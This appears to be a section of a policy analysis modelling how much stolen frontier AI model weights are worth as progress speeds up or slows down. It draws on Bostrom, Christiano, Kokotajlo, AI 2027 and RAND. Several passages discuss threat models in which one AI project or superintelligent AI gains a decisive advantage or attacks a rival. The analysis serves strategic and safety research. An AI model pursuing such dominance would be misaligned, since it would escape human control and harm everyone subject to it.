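Cutting the thief off from the leader's other models could do more lasting damage. Suppose the thief's laboratory relied on distillation, and losing access slows it from 1 point a month to 0.8. It still gains 18 point-months in the first six months. After that it is worse off than if it had stolen nothing, by 2.4 points at the end of a year and by more each month. After 15 months its losses cancel the entire original gain. Chinese developers have reportedly got around such restrictions before, so the leader might not manage to slow them this much. But a follower that learns a lot from the leader's public service risks losing that access if it steals the weights.

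## How does the answer change if frontier progress speeds up?

In the running example, the leader gains 1.25 points a month and the follower, six points behind, gains 1. If the leader doubles its speed, a model stolen that day falls behind the frontier twice as fast, and is six points behind after 2.4 months instead of 4.8. That alone doesn't make the theft worth any less, because the follower would still have needed six months to build an equal model. Faster progress matters to the follower mainly if it also changes the follower's own speed, or if the follower waits and steals a later model.

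### Three ways to speed up

The follower could keep its old pace, double its speed along with the leader, or still match each of the leader's models after six months. The table compares these three cases with a baseline in which nothing changes.

| | No change | Only the leader doubles | Both double | Follower always takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft today** | | | | |
| Leader regains its six-point lead (months) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
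| Matching time M (months) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Total advantage (point-months) | 18 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| **Theft in a year** | | | | |
| Capability gap D (points) | 9 | 24 | 12 | 15 |
| Trailing lag L (months) | 7.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Matching time M (months) | 9 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Total advantage (point-months) | 40.5 | 288 | 36 | 45 |

If only the leader speeds up, the gap reaches 24 points within a year, and the follower would need two more years to match the model the leader has by then. Stealing that model would be worth about seven times as much as stealing the leader's model on the same date if the leader had not sped up.

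If both double, a theft today saves the thief three months instead of six, so it is worth half as much. A theft a year from now is also worth less than it would have been without the speed-up. The gap is larger, at 12 points instead of 9, but the thief's own lab covers it in six months instead of nine.

A follower that always takes six months behaves like the one in Nelson and Phelps's simpler model. It reaches 160 on the old schedule and then repeats the leader's faster climb. The gap settles at 15 points, twice the 7.5 it would have been at the leader's old speed. The advantage from a theft also doubles, from 22.5 to 45 point-months, although it lasts no longer.

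It takes a while to find out which case applies. If both have sped up, the follower's faster gains show it early. But if the follower keeps gaining a point a month, nobody can tell during the first six months whether it will stay at that pace or speed up six months after the leader did. In both cases it reaches 160 after six months, and the gap grows by 1.5 points a month until then. The trailing lag doesn't settle it either, because it rises from 4.8 to 6 months over that period, just as it would have if nobody had sped up. The follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old speed.

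The best test is how long the follower takes to match models that the leader released after speeding up. In the example, a model released one month after the change takes the follower 7.5 months to match if only the leader has sped up, 3.25 if both have, and 6 if the delay is fixed. Someone who watched only the trailing lag could miss large changes. If both developers double their speed, the lag is 4.8 months today and 4.8 months a year from now, even though the gap in points has doubled.

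### Is a lead of a few months enough to win?

The point-months in the table assign the same value to a month however fast progress is. Several writers have argued that a month's lead becomes far more valuable when progress is fast, perhaps enough to let one project dominate everyone else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace (2014) summarised it for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. Bostrom asks whether a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. That depends on how the lag between projects compares with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasts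 days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

For takeoffs in between, the outcome depends on whether progress accelerates. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff with a rival six months behind. The leader takes nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach superintelligence. It therefore finishes three months before the rival reaches even the first of these points. The lag stays at six months, as in the fixed-delay case, but the difference in capability becomes enormous.

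Stealing the leader's weights near the end of such a takeoff would be worth far more than six months of ordinary progress. Bostrom thought that a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the leader closely. One of Grace's readers asked why someone with the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the rival might have different computing resources and might be slow to accept that its own approach would lose. The first reader's point seems stronger for a thief that has the finished weights and enough chips to run them.

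Grace also published a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread. The rest of the world does research faster than a small group with better technology, and so overtakes it unless the group's technical lead outweighs its smaller size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and thought that unlikely. The leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller jump.

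The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a different result from Bostrom's in a draft paper about whether one superintelligent AI or several would survive a conflict. In their basic model, the length of the takeoff makes no difference. The first AI is ready to attack once it has completed its takeoff and prepared the attack. The second has its defences ready after the lag, its own takeoff and the time it takes to prepare them. Since the takeoff takes equally long for both, it cancels out, and the first AI wins if

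attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A rival 60 days behind loses, but one 15 days behind has its defences ready in time. A theft that cut the lag from 60 days to nothing would therefore save the rival. The theft would make no difference if attacks were quicker to prepare than defences, because the rival would lose even with no lag.

The conflict with Bostrom is smaller than it looks. A steeper takeoff could make the leader so much more capable that it prepares an attack in days instead of months. A follower would then lose with a lag that used to be harmless. In the model, a thief also takes off as fast as the leader, which is doubtful if the thief has a tenth of the leader's chips.

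### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

Both of those arguments allow for very rapid change. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed more gradual change, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and still estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world.

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country got 30 years ahead of all its rivals. But if progress were ten times as fast, a three-year lead would amount to the same advantage, and at a hundred times the speed, a 0.3-year lead would be enough. Technology projects do sometimes get that far ahead.

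Leaks could shorten such a lead. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only a little more frequent, because the people and institutions would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to make its own. If progress speeds up and spying doesn't, a thief falls further behind between thefts. A thief that steals the leader's model once a year falls 15 points behind before the next theft if the leader gains 1.25 points a month, and 30 points behind if the leader gains 2.5.

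Kokotajlo later found a serious flaw in his argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 10 a year, so the project has a three-year lead. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, the rival discovers 100 ideas a year and needs less than four months to find those 30. In this report's terms, the capability gap stays the same, but the matching time falls to a tenth of what it was.

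He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. This represents a follower with a fixed delay, and it holds only if each project relies on its own discoveries. If the leader gets only a tenth of its new ideas from its own staff and the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

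So a project that begins with a three-year lead can't count on keeping it while the world speeds up tenfold. Kokotajlo thought keeping the lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought slow-moving espionage would help the leader, but wasn't sure it would help enough. When a reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "Maybe".

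When progress is fast, a theft that saves only a few months can still be decisive if power depends on how much more capable one side is. The theft is less useful if power depends on having time to act, for instance to build weapons or train an army to use them, because it saves less time. Hacking seems closer to the first case and most military production to the second.

### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

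*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind, which is close to the real lag that year.

China's leaders expect to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company will improve its security afterwards. They can steal the current model, Agent-1, which would speed up their research by nearly 50 percent, or wait for a better one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research into better algorithms.

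By August, DeepCent is two months behind instead of six. But AI now speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times, compared with 10 times for DeepCent, and DeepCent's overall progress is about half as fast as OpenBrain's, mainly because it has fewer chips. If those speeds held, DeepCent would need about four months to make the two months of progress that separate them. *AI 2027* therefore describes the gap as more likely to lengthen than to shorten. The stolen weights also weren't the only reason the gap narrowed, because spies passed on algorithms and the design of the next model.

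The gap looks different when measured in research instead of months. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, so a lag of six months amounts to about nine months of ordinary research. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a lag of two months amounts to somewhere between 20 and 50 months of it. The lag has fallen by two thirds, but the amount of research it represents has at least doubled. (Chips accumulate at the normal rate in the story, which makes the increase in total progress smaller.)

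DeepCent never steals the weights of a later model. One of the scenario's authors has called this choice a toss-up, but gave two reasons for it. The United States could quickly make another theft harder and slower, and China was only two or three months behind through 2027, so it had less to gain. The first reason is the better explanation. The second is sound if a theft's value is measured in the calendar months it saves, but it is much weaker if two months now contain more research than six months did before, as they do in the story.

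A critic of the scenario objected to its single dominant company, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed close together. The critic expected leads to stay short because researchers change employers, talk to each other at parties and publish results. A co-author of the scenario agreed that the race had turned out closer than expected, but still thought it reasonable to guess that in a few years one company would be a couple of months ahead.

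Like the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy, the movement of staff and ideas speeds up followers when the leader speeds up, which limits both the gap and the value of a theft. But this works best between companies in the same city. Chinese developers benefit from published research, but fewer of their staff come from OpenAI or go to its parties. The movement of staff and ideas is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a lasting lead for one American company than a lasting American lead over China.

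### When a lead feeds on itself

In these arguments, the leader gets ahead by using AI to improve AI. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies and shows that an early lead can also grow in other ways. It examines when such a lead fades and when it becomes permanent. The leader can be ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in hardware. Each advantage can increase the others, because better AI spreads more widely, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more data centres.

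The equation for the technology gap, x, has three terms:

dx/dt = φ + λx + βz

Here z is the gap in the use of AI, β determines how much the technology improves with wider use, and φ is a constant push in the leader's favour. If λ is negative, because imitation outweighs the leader's advantages, a large gap tends to shrink. If λ is positive, the existing gap contributes to its own growth.

Leaving out the use of AI for simplicity, the equation also shows how the effect of a theft changes over time. Suppose a theft completely closes a gap of x₀. After t months, the follower is x₀e^(λt) better off than it would have been without the theft. φ drops out because it affects the follower equally in both cases. With a gap of six points and λ at −0.1 a month, the follower is still 1.8 points better off after a year. With λ at +0.1, it is almost 20 points better off, because the six-point gap would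 have compounded without the theft.

This result overstates what weights alone can do, because the weights don't include the methods for building the next model. The thief also lacks the leader's data centres, customers and experience, which in Sytsma's model can help the leader keep pulling ahead.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, imitation and slow investment wear down the early lead, and in others the lead grows into extreme economic dominance. Wider use and reinvestment alone can produce this dominance, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. Acting helps the follower much more while the gap is small. Most countermeasures do little against dominance that comes from self-improving AI, but the follower can delay or prevent dominance that comes from gradual accumulation.

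The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that both sides can deploy it reliably, so it shows what could happen rather than forecasting what will. It suggests that the date of a theft may matter as much as the quality of the stolen model. If the leader's advantage is already helping it pull further ahead, a country that holds out for a better model, as China does in *AI 2027*, falls further behind while it waits.

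### Is progress speeding up, and for whom?

Anthropic's chief executive thinks progress has sped up, writing in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). METR also estimates that Anthropic has almost doubled its pace since October 2025, though the estimated speed-up was smaller when METR included other developers' models.

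Public scores on the ECI show a smaller change. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in mid-September with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. The frontier had gained more than nine points since late February, a rate of about 17 points a year. That is faster than the average of 14 points a year since September 2024, but far from double.

Unreleased models make this harder to interpret. If the frontier includes Mythos Preview from its announcement in April, at scaling01's estimate of 161 points, then the frontier rose only about five points over the next five months. By that measure, progress was fastest in the winter and slower in the summer, the opposite of what Amodei describes. But by September the companies may have had much stronger models that nobody outside had scored. Amodei knows more about Anthropic's unreleased models than the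 index captures, but he is also arguing for a policy.

The followers have kept up so far. The score of Moonshot's best model rose nine points between January and July. The gap between the best public American model and the best Chinese one was 8.4 points in late February and 8.7 in mid-September. The September figure uses the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table at the start of that month. If only American developers had sped up, the gap should have grown clearly. Two developers' scores over seven months are weak evidence, but they fit a speed-up shared by both sides better than one limited to the leaders.

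Leaders may benefit more because they have more computing power. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. A company with more chips can run more copies of its AI researchers and test more of their ideas. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it supports the export controls that protect the lead, but the gap in chips is large.

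Some evidence suggests that AI is helping the leading labs' own staff. Epoch AI found that on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged code that would have taken very high effort, compared with about 2 percent a year earlier. That measures programming, which is only part of research. There is no similar figure for Moonshot or Z.ai, which can also use strong coding models.

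Extra copies may also bring diminishing returns. In a report Epoch AI published in July, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. If so, a leader with ten times as many copies would get much less than ten times the benefit, and a follower with fewer chips would fall less far behind.

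For now, the most likely case seems to be that both sides are speeding up modestly, which makes a theft worth slightly fewer months. Public scores offer little evidence that only the leader is speeding up. That case would be the hardest to detect, because the companies would see it in their internal models first, and it would raise the value of stolen weights the most.

### What a slowdown would do

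Several companies and governments have discussed slowing frontier progress instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes laws to do this. One would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) in Michael Parekh's newsletter. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also postponed training. According to Parekh, it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks or more, from November to January.

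Suppose such measures halve the leader's speed, from 1.25 points a month to 0.625, while the follower still gains 1 point a month. A model stolen today then stays within six points of the frontier for 9.6 months instead of 4.8. The thief's total advantage is still 18 point-months, because its own laboratory still needs six months to build an equal model.

Later thefts lose nearly all their value. The follower is now gaining on the leader, and after a year it is only 1.5 points behind. Stealing the leader's model then would be worth about one point-month, compared with 40.5 if the leader had kept its old pace. After 16 months the follower catches up and can build for itself any model it could steal.

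That assumes the follower doesn't depend on the leader. If the follower always takes six months to reproduce whatever the leader has done, it slows down too. The gap then settles at 3.75 points instead of 7.5, and a theft is worth half as much, but the follower never catches up. As tilmanr and Schaeffer pointed out, Chinese capabilities come partly from American ones, so real followers would probably close the gap more slowly than the 16-month figure implies. But Moonshot and Z.ai do enough research of their own that they probably wouldn't slow down as much as the leader.

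A single delay has a milder effect. If the leader's next model comes out six weeks late, a stolen copy of the current one stays level with the frontier for six more weeks. Meanwhile the follower gains 1.5 points, so the new model leads it by 4.5 points instead of six, and stealing that model is worth about 10 point-months instead of 18.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would still let a company sell a new model and continue its research with older ones, so it might slow the leader only a little. But frontier releases now come 51 days apart on average, by Cloutier and colleagues' count, so if the rule covered every new frontier model, some would be out of date before they could help build anything. A thief could ignore the rule and use a stolen model for research from the first day, while the company that trained it was still waiting.

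How long the leader can slow down without losing its lead also depends on the matching time. If the leader stopped completely, the follower in the example would draw level after six months, not the 4.8 months that the trailing lag suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei gives international coordination a much smaller role.

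A theft would make a slowdown by one country even harder. A leader with a six-month head start could in principle spend those months on safety research before anyone else had an equally capable model. But if a rival has stolen the leader's model, it already has that capability when the pause begins.
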